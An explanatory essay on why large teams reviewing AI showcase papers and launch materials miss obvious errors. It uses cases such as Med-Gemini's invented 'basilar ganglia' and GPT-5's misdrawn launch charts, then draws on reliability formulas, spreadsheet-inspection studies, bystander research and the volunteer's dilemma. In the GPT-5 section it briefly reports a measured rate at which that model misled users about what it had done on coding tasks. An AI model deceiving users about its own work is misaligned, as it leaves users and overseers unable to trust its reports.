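# Why large teams reviewing AI outputs miss obvious errors

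## How errors got past many reviewers: four cases

AI developers publish test scores, launch charts and research papers about what their models can do, sometimes with hundreds of results at a time. Many people may read this material before it is published, yet some of it has still contained errors that an outsider spotted at once. The obvious remedy is to add reviewers, and there are three competing positions on whether that helps. The first is that more independent checks catch more errors, the second is that each reviewer takes less responsibility as the group grows, and the third is that reviewers miss the same errors.

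In this section, a showcase paper is a paper, post or presentation in which a developer shows what its model can do. A model evaluation is a test of an AI model, together with the questions, answer key, scoring and report. Most showcase papers are based on model evaluations, so errors in them can come from the test or the write-up.

### The "basilar ganglia"

In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of models adapted from its general-purpose Gemini models for medical work. One of the accompanying papers, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Yang, Xu, Sellergren and colleagues, 2024), included a report that the model had generated from a CT scan of a patient's head. The findings listed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood). The "basilar ganglia" do not exist. The model had combined the names of the basal ganglia,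 which lie deep in the brain and help to control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

The phrase was not tucked away in an appendix. The authors captioned the example "correct abnormal case", and Corrado and Barral (2024), in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Google's blog post on the release, highlighted the infarct in green as something the original radiologist had missed. It was the very thing readers were supposed to look at. (The next sentence of the model's output, oddly, is that no infarction is seen.)

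The paper lists 47 authors. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), which made the case widely known, reported more than 50 and said medical professionals had reviewed the paper before publication. Bryan Moore, an outside neurologist who had seen the authors promoting their work, noticed the mistake. He flagged it to Google on LinkedIn and wrote to authors directly.

Google first changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without saying so, and employees told Moore that it was a typo. After he complained in public, the company restored the model's original wording and added a caption describing "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data. Google was now conceding that the model, rather than a person typing, had produced the error and that people had let it through. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at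 Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought a hallucination (a model's fluent invention) was much more likely than a typo. Google maintained that the meaning of the report was unchanged.

When The Verge's article appeared, fifteen months after the paper, the paper still contained the error and carried no note about it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* dates the paper to 6 May 2024 and the article to 4 August 2025. Two other articles got details wrong. Tangermann wrote in *Doctors Horrified After Google's Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part* that the error took over a year to be caught, but according to The Verge, Moore caught it early and the year passed afterwards. Republic World's *Google's Medical AI Made Up a Brain Part* placed the finding in a medical journal, but the paper was a preprint, posted without waiting for a journal's peer review, so Google arranged whatever checking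 took place.

### What the reviewers were reviewing

Of the paper's 47 authors, the number with both the knowledge to catch a false anatomical term and a reason to read a head CT report closely was probably closer to nine than to 47. The list of contributions groups them by main area of work, with four under computed tomography, five under a clinical heading, four under genomics, four under pathology and nine under leadership. Many worked across areas, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The list also doesn't identify a named owner for the figure containing the error, meaning one person responsible for checking it.

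Medical professionals did examine the model's output, but for another purpose. A single radiologist graded its reports on 92 head scans against those that human radiologists had originally written, and commented on each rating. The grades depended on which report captured more of the relevant findings and whether each would lead to the correct management of the patient. A report with a garbled term could therefore still pass if the reader understood what was meant. According to the paper, some of the reports that would have led to correct care contained errors that did not directly affect it. The radiologist rated 53% of the model's reports as acceptable, and only 17% as equal to or better than the originals.

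The paper states that a radiologist reviewed every example in its chest X-ray figure. The radiologist noticed that the model had reported an increased front-to-back chest diameter, which doctors usually detect from a side view that the model did not have. This mistake is subtler than an invented body part. The caption to the head CT examples doesn't mention a similar review, although the paper refers in general terms to expert review of its examples. Perhaps nobody reviewed the CT figure in the same way. Google did not directly answer when The Verge asked how the CT error had been missed.

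So "medical professionals reviewed it" can mean several things, and the same goes for most model evaluations. Whoever writes the questions usually drafts the answer key too, and specialists may then check a sample of both. Engineers write and test the scoring code. Experts grade outputs that a program cannot score. Each of these people sees a part. Yang and colleagues corrected wrong labels in one public set of chest X-rays and removed overlaps between training and test material in others, which is careful work on the inputs, and no amount of it would bring anyone to the wording of a figure. (Reviewers of questions have their own failures, as when clinicians who inspected MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, judged 7.4% of its questions unfit for use.)

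The showcase paper comes last, when somebody assembles the scores and picks the examples. Its authors review it, along with any managers or communications staff who must approve the release. If the authors submit it to a journal, an editor and usually two or three outside experts also review it. Outside experts don't review a launch presentation.

### Four ways for a review to fail

An error that reaches the public has got past every stage of a review, but reviews break down at different points:

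- Nobody looked. No one competent to spot the error examined the thing that contained it.
- Someone looked and did not see. The error was in front of a reviewer, who missed it.
- Someone saw and did not speak. A reviewer noticed, and kept quiet or assumed that others would deal with it.
- Someone spoke and nothing changed. The objection reached people who could have acted, and they did not.

Psychologists have terms for some ways a group might make these failures more likely. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone, and would lead reviewers to look at an error without noticing it. Diffusion of responsibility is feeling less obliged to act because others could act too. It could keep a reviewer from looking at all, or from speaking up. The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to step in when others are present.

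Before release, the Med-Gemini error was a case of either "nobody looked" or "someone looked and did not see", and the public record does not settle which. After release, Moore reported the error. The message clearly reached someone at Google, because it led the company to edit its blog post, but the paper did not change.

#### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream in August 2025. One slide compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software faults. The bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, labelled 52.8, was taller than the bar for an older OpenAI model, o3, labelled 69.1. Viewers could see this error without any expertise. Another slide showed GPT-5 with a 50.0% deception rate on coding tasks, which is roughly how often it misleads the user about what it has done. OpenAI later gave the figure as 16.5%.

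Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed late-night changes by tired staff. If he is right, the most likely failure is that nobody checked the slides again after those changes. Ten people may approve a slide in the afternoon, but if someone redraws it at midnight, nobody has reviewed the new version. It is unclear from his account whether anyone was supposed to check the final slides, or whether anyone noticed the bars but said nothing because the broadcast was about to start.

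Fatigue and haste explain the errors on both slides better than bias toward the product does, though two slides are not much evidence. Reviewers missed the bar heights, which flattered GPT-5. But they also missed the deception figure, which was about three times the corrected number and made the new model look worse.

#### The rat figure in a Frontiers journal

In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article on the stem cells that give rise to sperm. Its authors disclosed that they had made the illustrations with the image generator Midjourney. One illustration showed a rat with enormous genitals and had labels such as "testtomcels" and "dissilced". Readers shared it on social media, and the journal retracted the article within days.

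Unlike Google's paper, this article had been through peer review. Its publisher, Frontiers, stated that one of the reviewers had raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for revisions, that the authors had not responded, and that its own process had failed to act on this. Many people had taken the article as proof that the reviewers had not read it. More reviewers would not have helped, because the journal would have overlooked their objections too.

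One of the article's reviewers told the news site Vice that he assessed only the science and that the publisher was responsible for deciding about AI-generated figures. Frontiers did not say which reviewer had objected, so his remark is hard to interpret. He may never have examined the figures, or he may have seen the problem and considered it someone else's job. If he did notice the labels and let them pass, this is the closest any of the four cases comes to a reviewer seeing an error and not reporting it. Such failures are seldom recorded, because only the person who kept quiet knows about them.

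#### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 unsolved mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the cause was one wrong plus or minus sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, along with a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify hypotheses. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that one error invalidated three papers and that he expected people to find more errors.

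A sign error deep in a proof is harder to spot than a misdrawn bar. This case also had fewer readers relative to the material: Med-Gemini had dozens of authors for one paper, whereas this release had hundreds of papers, each of which only a handful of specialists could judge. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. A sign error that breaks an argument would fail that check. But Lean does not verify that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had posed. The paper notes that four days after the release no one had confirmed that the statements matched, because no one had yet checked.

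It is unclear who read the three withdrawn manuscripts before release, so they could belong under "nobody looked" or "someone looked and did not see". The response was better than in the other cases. OpenAI withdrew the papers in under a day and explained the gap in each one, whereas Google's paper stood uncorrected for over a year. In *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, a company spokesperson welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and described the corrections as part of an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. Leech and colleagues also regard such repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics. The same news report quotes an association of professional mathematicians that objected to the whole arrangement because mathematicians had not asked for this work. Both sides describe a release in which the public does much of the reviewing.

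### Why famous failures cannot settle the question

These cases became famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show whether large teams do better or worse than small ones. When a colleague catches a misdrawn bar in a chart the evening before a launch, nobody outside the company hears of it, so the record leaves out errors that large teams catch. It also leaves out most of small teams' failures. A Google paper with 47 authors has many readers, some of them looking for faults, while a similar error in a three-author paper in a minor journal may go unnoticed for years. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* describes how the news site 404 Media searched for the stock chatbot phrase "As of my last knowledge update" and found 115 articles that appeared to contain pasted AI text, which anyone with a search engine could have found earlier.

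The mathematics release illustrates a second difficulty, which is measuring how well reviewers check. In the first few days OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of 722 manuscripts, about 2.4%. Nobody knows how many errors remain, so this figure doesn't show what share of the manuscripts had errors or how good the checking was. Calculating a reviewer's detection rate, the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds, requires knowing how many there were to begin with. Researchers get around this by planting errors in a document and measuring what share of them reviewers find. They should also count false alarms, where a reviewer reports an error that isn't one, since a reviewer who objected to every line would have a perfect detection rate.

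The corresponding measure for a group is pooled detection, the share of errors found by at least one reviewer. Suppose a document contains ten errors and each of two reviewers finds four. If they find the same four, pooled detection is 40% and the second reviewer has added nothing. If they find eight different errors, it is 80%. Where a real pair falls in that range depends partly on whether they are independent reviewers, meaning that one missing an error makes the other no more likely to miss it. Reviewers who tend to overlook the same errors have correlated misses. Misses can be correlated even in a blinded review, where reviewers can't see each other's findings as they can in an open review. Two radiologists who never speak to each other may both read past "basilar" because they both know what the phrase ought to be.

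## The case that more reviewers catch more errors

People who favor adding reviewers assume that reviewers usually don't miss the same errors. They expect a second reader to catch some of the errors the first missed, and a third to catch some of those that remain. Engineers reason this way about machines, and hospitals, armed forces and open-source programmers have applied the same reasoning to people.

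### Backups, second checks and many eyeballs

In reliability engineering, a parallel or redundant system keeps working as long as at least one of its components works. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, calculates the chance that such a system fails by multiplying its components' chances of failing. If each of two pumps has a 10% chance of failing this year, the chance that both fail is 1%. The calculation assumes that the components operate independently, so it doesn't cover a power cut that stops both pumps. In a review team that works this way, an error gets through only if every reviewer misses it.

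The US armed forces do not let anyone work on a nuclear weapon alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) gives the purpose as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" or an unauthorized one. The rule guards against sabotage as well as mistakes, so it is only partly a method of catching errors. But it sets a useful condition, described in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, that both people must know the task and each must be able to detect the other's incorrect actions. Few of the Med-Gemini authors would have met that condition for a head CT report.

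In medicine, an independent double check means that two people separately verify a drug, dose or pump setting without knowing each other's result. According to *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organization, such checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. That is the top of a wide range, and what the checker is looking for can evidently matter as much as having a checker. In one simulation, a second nurse using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, compared with 80% when the checklist also had a prompt to verify the patient's identity.

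A systematic review questioned whether double checks work. ISMP replied, in PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, that almost half of the studies in the review could show only whether staff carried out the checks. Most also did not separate independent checks from "primed" ones, where one person suggests to the other what to find. A nurse who holds up a syringe and says "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" has primed the checker. The objection is fair, but it also leaves fewer studies to support double checks.

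The boldest version of the position comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who set out in *Release Early, Release Often* to explain why Linux had so few bugs. Linux is an operating system with publicly readable source code, and volunteers around the world had helped write it. Raymond argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. His more careful version was that, with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds pointed out that the person who finds the problem is often not the one who sees how to fix it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

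Raymond had three reasons for expecting this to work with very large numbers of people. First, programmers writing software together have to coordinate, and the effort this takes grows roughly with the square of their number, but people hunting for bugs hardly need to talk to one another as long as each can report to someone in charge. Second, each person uses the program in a slightly different way and brings different tools, so a bug most of them miss may be obvious to one. Third, they volunteer, and anyone who takes the trouble to study the code and send in a fix probably has something to contribute. People who co-author a company's paper are usually more alike than that, and few of them joined to look for mistakes.

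Raymond's evidence, that Linux had not collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, was weak because nobody had counted them. Critics returned to his claim in April 2014, after Heartbleed was discovered. This was a serious security flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. As Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* recounts, the flaw had been in openly readable code for more than two years. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a blog post from the same week, rejected the idea that open-source software is inherently more secure. Security depends on whether people really look at the code. Raymond's defenders can accept this and say that OpenSSL had too few eyeballs. But if only people who really looked count, it is hard to know how many a program has had, and any bug that survives can be blamed on having too few.

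### The pooled-detection formula

Let p be one reviewer's detection rate, so that the reviewer finds any given error with probability p and misses it with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one reviewer finds the error. Pooled detection is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

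In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that if people each find 70% of errors, two together would find 91% and three would find 97.3%. The table adds larger groups and a weaker reviewer, who finds 30%.

| Reviewers | Pooled detection, p = 0.7 | Added by the last reviewer (percentage points) | Pooled detection, p = 0.3 | Added by the last reviewer (percentage points) |
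|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 91% | 21 | 51% | 21 |
| 3 | 97.3% | 6.3 | 65.7% | 14.7 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 1.9 | 76.0% | 10.3 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 0.6 | 83.2% | 7.2 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1 | 97.2% | 1.2 |

Ten weak reviewers do about as well as three strong ones, which makes the position attractive to anyone with plenty of staff and few experts.

The columns for the last reviewer follow from a subtraction. The nth reviewer adds the difference between pooled detection with n reviewers and with n − 1:

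[1 − (1 − p)^n] − [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)] = (1 − p)^(n−1) − (1 − p)^n = p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The first n − 1 reviewers miss a share (1 − p)^(n−1) of the errors, and the nth reviewer finds a fraction p of those. Each reviewer's gain is 1 − p times the previous one's, so the gains always shrink. They shrink faster when reviewers are better, because better reviewers leave fewer errors for the next one to find.

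Later reviewers may report few new errors even if they read as carefully as the first. Suppose a paper contains ten errors and each reviewer independently finds 30% of them. The tenth reviewer will find three errors on average, of which only 0.12 will be new. So a manager who notices that the last few reviewers rarely report anything new can't conclude that they have stopped reading.

Someone who favors large reviews can answer that a reviewer's contribution should be measured by the fraction of remaining errors they catch, not by the percentage points they add. At p = 0.7, the fourth reviewer adds only 1.9 points but catches 70% of the remaining errors, as every extra reviewer does, cutting them from 2.7% to 0.8% of the total. This matters when a single missed error is enough to cause embarrassment or harm. If a paper starts with ten errors and three strong reviewers read it, the chance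 that they find all ten is 0.973^10, or about 76%, so roughly one such paper in four would still go out with an error in it.

The formula could also explain why outsiders quickly spot errors that reviewers missed. Suppose any one reader has only a 1% chance of noticing an error. Ten reviewers inside the company have just under a 10% chance of catching it. If a thousand people read the paper after release, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.004%. Once somebody posts the error online, it will seem obvious to everyone who looks at the right spot. The reviewers may have been no worse at finding errors than the outsiders, but there were far fewer of them. This explanation fits a subtle slip in a technical figure better than it fits the GPT-5 bar chart, where a large share of viewers could see the problem.

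### Spreadsheets with planted errors

Real reviewers need not behave like the formula. Two experiments with spreadsheets show how close they come.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to sixty undergraduates, who inspected it alone and then met in groups of three to inspect it again. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average. Panko (2007) reports in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that groups found 83%, and that the improvement came from the errors individuals had most trouble finding.

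Adding reviewers clearly helped, though by less than the formula would give. Three independent reviewers who each find 63% of errors should together find 95%, but Panko's groups found 83%. In a software experiment he cites, individuals found 23% and teams of three found 44%, which is also below the 54% the formula gives. The most likely reason is that some errors were hard for everyone to find.

In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008), 34 accounting and finance students worked alone on a workbook containing 42 planted errors and corrected 58% of them on average. The researchers then combined the students' individual results into all 5,984 possible hypothetical groups of three, counting an error as corrected if any member had corrected it. These groups corrected an average of 81% of the errors.

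So three people who pooled their results without ever speaking did nearly as well as three who met. The results are even closer when measured by the share of an individual's missed errors that the group recovered, which was 54% for Panko's groups and 55% for the groups that never met. Bishop and McDaid also report that the gain in Panko's study came only from pooling the different errors that members had already found individually. Although his groups had extra time and a second look at the spreadsheet, discussion apparently turned up nothing further.

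The near match is partly luck, because the two studies used different spreadsheets and different students, and Bishop and McDaid counted corrections while Panko counted detections. It still supports the view that more reviewers catch more errors, but the benefit seems to come from their reading separately. A company could get that benefit by collecting written lists without holding a meeting. A meeting might help in deciding which reported errors are real, which neither figure measures.

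Under favorable conditions, people can come closer to the formula than the spreadsheet groups did. In one of Cymek's experiments, participants searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. Some worked alone and found 39.8% of the targets. Others believed they were half of a pair whose members could not see each other's marks. When Cymek combined their results, the pairs had found 70.9%, compared with the roughly 64% expected from two independent people at the solo rate. The pairs did better because each member found somewhat more than the solo searchers, although that difference was not statistically significant. With the members' actual rates of roughly 50% and 46%, the formula gives 73%, slightly more than the pairs found. Their misses therefore overlapped only slightly more than independent misses would, perhaps because finding a letter in visual noise depends more on where someone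 happens to look than on what they know.

### What the formula assumes

Four conditions have to hold before a company can use the formula to decide how many reviewers it needs:

- Equal effort at every group size. Each reviewer has the same detection rate whether there are two reviewers or twenty.
- Independent misses. Reviewers share no blind spots.
- Every find counts. Reviewers report what they notice, and someone corrects it properly.
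- Cheap false alarms. Sorting real errors from mistaken reports costs little.

Each of the other two positions contradicts one of the first two conditions. One holds that reviewers feel less responsible in larger groups, so p, each reviewer's chance of catching an error, falls as the number of reviewers n rises. The other holds that reviewers miss the same errors, so multiplying their individual chances of missing an error overstates the group's chance of catching it.

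Equal effort also means that every reviewer examines the part that contains the error. ISMP describes how a hospital might discover that a prescriber, a computer system, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate a cancer patient's body surface area, while nobody verifies that the chemotherapy is for the correct day of the treatment cycle. Having another pharmacist repeat the calculation would still leave nobody checking the treatment day.

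Finding an error doesn't help if nobody acts on it, as when a reviewer objected to the rat figure and the journal published it anyway. A correction can also be wrong. Bishop and McDaid gave their workbook to thirteen professionals as well as the students, and one planted error was a formula that referred to the wrong cell on another worksheet. Of the professionals, 38% fixed it and another 46% noticed it but replaced it with a different error, so most of their spreadsheets would still have had a wrong formula. Torvalds may have been right that finding a bug is usually harder than fixing it, but more of these professionals failed at fixing the error than at finding it.

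False alarms also increase with group size. Cymek's pairs raised an average of 3.00 over 320 images, against 1.60 for people working alone. That difference matters little in a laboratory, but the ratio of false alarms to new errors rises as a group grows, because a document contains a limited number of errors but can draw any number of mistaken objections. If each reviewer of the earlier paper with ten errors finds 30% of them and raises one false alarm that nobody else raises, the first reviewer reports three real errors for one false alarm. By the tenth reviewer, there are about eight false alarms for each new error.

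## The case that more reviewers make each one check less

People who distrust large reviews argue that each reviewer makes less effort as the team grows. Their evidence comes from experiments on bystanders in emergencies, experiments on effort in groups, and a game theory model in which leaving a job to others is a reasonable choice. Very little of it concerns documents, and experiments on people who check the same work came later.

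### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the New York Times reported that 38 neighbors had watched without calling the police. Later researchers found no evidence for so many passive witnesses. But the story led Darley and Latané to ask, in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), whether the number of witnesses might itself have kept people from helping. Several witnesses share the responsibility for helping and the blame for doing nothing, which would fall entirely on a lone witness. If they can't see one another, each can also suppose that somebody else has already called the police.

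Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter said he would not be listening. Every voice except the participant's was a recording. The first speaker said he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he seemed to have one. He asked for help, choked and went quiet. Some participants believed that only they had heard him, and others believed that one or four other people had heard him too. The researchers timed how long each participant took to leave the room and tell someone.

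| Other people thought to be listening | Participants | Reported before the victim was cut off | Average time to respond (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 |

When the researchers stopped timing at six minutes, everyone who thought no one else was listening had reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening.

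The people who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these participants had never decided against helping and were still hesitating when the time ran out. Participants in the larger groups also said they had been aware of the others but that this hadn't affected what they did. If people are that bad at noticing the effect in themselves, a company won't learn much by asking its reviewers whether a long list of reviewers makes them careless.

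One variation is relevant to teams that include an expert. The other listener introduced himself as a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards, which gave participants a good excuse to leave the matter to him. All five participants still reported the seizure. Five people are too few to establish much, but they showed no sign of deferring to the expert.

### One person's chance of acting and the group's

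A victim needs only one witness to help, so Darley and Latané estimated the chance that at least one person in a group would act. Their calculation amounts to the pooled-detection formula, where p is now the chance that each witness acts when n witnesses are present. With the rates in the table, the formula gives an 85% chance of help with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five. Each witness's lower chance of helping almost exactly canceled the advantage of having more witnesses.

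But larger groups were slower. At 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone witness and no chance from a group of five. By six minutes the difference had disappeared, because if each of five witnesses has a 62% chance of acting, at least one almost certainly will. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the data. The 31% is four people out of thirteen. If one more had acted in time, the estimate for five witnesses would have been 91% instead of 84%, and if one fewer had, it would have been 73%.

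The drop in individual helping has held up well. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when the bystanders knew one another, and when the others were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing or people present only virtually. A wrong label on a chart endangers nobody, which should make the effect stronger among reviewers. Colleagues know one another, which should weaken it, although a reviewer may know the other forty only as names on an approval list.

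A second witness can make help more or less likely, depending on the danger. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of people sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two real witnesses had each acted at these paired rates independently, the woman's chance of getting help from at least one of them would have been about 12% with the small man, far below the 50% from a lone witness, and 64% with the large man, well above the 44%. An overlooked typo poses little danger, so it is much closer to the case of the small man.

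#### What happens in real street conflicts

The best evidence that groups do help comes from security camera footage. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated disagreements to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, though most bystanders did nothing. On average, 16 were present and just under four intervened.

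Help was also more likely in larger crowds. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by about 1.10. From the average odds of roughly ten to one, ten more bystanders would raise the chance of help from about 91% to 96%.

Philpot and colleagues counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as interventions, so the 90.9% intervention rate is less impressive than it sounds. They also couldn't assign people to crowds at random, so something else about busy streets may explain part of the pattern. They did not test whether each person was less likely to act in a larger crowd, so their result is compatible with the bystander effect. It refutes the popular inference that victims are worse off when more people are watching.

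#### Whether the bystanders can see each other

Some of the older experiments support the same conclusion when they are sorted by whether bystanders could see or talk to one another. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalyzed Latané and Steve Nida's 1981 review of more than 50 studies. In the great majority of those studies, individuals helped less in groups than alone. However, when bystanders knew of one another but could not see or talk to one another, victims got help from groups 89% of the time and from lone individuals 82% of the time. When they could, larger groups were no more likely to help than smaller ones, and in some comparisons groups were less likely to help than one person.

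(The review had put the figure for lone individuals at 84%, which left no significant difference. Someone had apparently added up 24 percentages and divided by 23. The slip sat in one of the most cited papers on the subject for about twenty years before Nida confirmed it to Stalder.)

Latané and Nida proposed three reasons why people are less likely to act in groups: they fear looking foolish, they take their cue from others who are doing nothing, and they feel less responsible. Only the last can operate when bystanders are hidden from each other. So in Stalder's data, diffusion of responsibility alone was too weak to cancel the advantage of having more people, and only visible inaction did so. Blinded and open review of documents differ in the same way. In open review, a reviewer may see twelve approvals and no comments, and each approval looks like a reason to think the paper is fine.

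The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the studies differed in other ways. Each hidden group also had only one real participant, so Latané and Nida used the formula to calculate what a full group would have done. Stalder did find the same pattern in three studies of online requests for help, two of which used real groups. As the number of recipients rose, each was less likely to reply, but the sender was more likely to get help.

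### Social loafing

Research on social loafing measures how hard people work once they have started, so it is closer to what a reviewer does with a document open than bystander experiments, which measure whether people act at all. Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies that compared people working alone with people whose efforts were pooled, on tasks from shouting and rope-pulling to generating ideas and rating poems. People did less when their efforts were pooled, by 0.44 standard deviations on average. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a typical person working alone does more work than about two-thirds of people working collectively.

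How many more errors would be missed at that figure depends on how much reviewers vary. Suppose reviewers working alone find 70% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A drop of 0.44 standard deviations would lower the average to about 63%. Two independent reviewers at that rate would find 87% of the errors, compared with 91% at full effort and 70% for one person working alone. Loafing of the usual size would make the second reviewer less useful but still well worth having.

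Karau and Williams explained loafing by arguing that people work hard when they expect their effort to bring about something they value. In a group, an individual's effort may not change the outcome, and the outcome may not affect what that individual gets. This fits the finding that loafing shrank or disappeared when somebody could identify and evaluate each person's contribution, or when nobody else's work could replace it. People also loafed less when the task meant something to them, and when they expected their co-workers to do badly.

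The condition about unique contributions is awkward for anyone designing a review. A second reviewer who reads the same pages is a backup, like a second pump, but people can change how carefully they work when they know they are backups. The better reviewers think their colleagues are, the less reason they have to read closely. On a paper with forty distinguished co-authors, each may be reassured by the other names.

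Even when several reviewers check the same paper, a company can identify each one's work, for example by having them hand in separate lists of errors. Evaluating those lists is harder. If a list is blank, nobody can tell whether the reviewer skimmed the paper or the paper had no errors.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Psychologists usually treat loafing and diffusion of responsibility as lapses. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed that something similar can happen among people who correctly calculate what is best for themselves. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985), any one person can provide something that benefits the whole group, but only by making a sacrifice. Everyone would prefer somebody else to do it, and if they all wait, nobody gets the benefit. Diekmann explicitly connected the game to Darley and Latané's work.

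Let c be the effort it takes one person to check a document, and b the benefit to each person if at least one person checks it. Assume that c is smaller than b and that one check is enough. A person working alone will always check, because b − c is greater than zero.

Now suppose there are n people, who decide at the same time without talking, and each of them abstains with probability q. Someone who checks gets b − c for certain. Someone who abstains gets b unless the other n − 1 people all abstain too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). If people are willing to leave the choice to chance, the two options must be worth the same:

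b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

Canceling b from both sides leaves c = b × q^(n−1), so each person abstains with probability

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody checks if all n abstain, which has probability

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If checking costs a fifth as much as it is worth to each person, c/b = 0.2, and the results are as follows.

| People | Chance that each one checks | Average number who check | Chance that nobody checks |
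|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 55.3% | 1.7 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 33.1% | 1.7 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 1.6 | 16.7% |

As the group grows beyond two people, the average number who check barely changes, so ten people do about as much checking in total as two. But the chance that nobody checks rises toward c/b, here 20%.

These figures hold b constant, which may make large groups look better than they are. If reviewers check partly to avoid blame, each has less to gain when forty people share it. If that raised c/b from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance that none of ten people checks would rise from 17% to 46%. However, *The Volunteer’s Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) lets the cost fall as more people volunteer, and a larger group can then be more likely to get the job done if the cost is low enough. This might apply to reviewers who share notes.

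The game also has solutions in which exactly one person checks and everyone else relies on that person. The document always gets checked and nobody duplicates the work. People who choose separately can't arrange who that person will be, but naming an owner would solve this.

#### What people do when they play it

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game for money in groups of two to twelve. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicted. But rounds without any volunteer became rarer as groups grew, while the theory predicted they would become more common. They could account for this by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model. If everyone occasionally volunteers against their own interest, a large group will probably contain someone who does.

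*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested much larger groups. Each of 648 people chose once whether to volunteer, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of volunteering of either 5 or 8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, close to the prediction. In a group of 103, 21% volunteered, although the prediction was under 1%. All twelve groups of fifteen had at least one volunteer, although the theory implies seven or eight should have had none. Only the groups of three often failed to produce a volunteer. They had at least one in 67% of cases at the lower cost and 41% at the higher.

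So people do hold back somewhat in groups, but far less than the model predicts. The problem in the large groups was waste instead, since about twenty people in the group of 103 paid for something that one of them could have provided.

*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) describes the experiment closest to reviewing, which involved real work. More than 2,000 people were hired through an online job platform to rate forum comments, including whether they contained hate speech. After rating 30 comments, the workers learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30. If anyone did so, everyone on the team would get a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. About 93% could recall the team size afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. They also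 minded the effort, and fewer volunteered when the extra work was unpaid.

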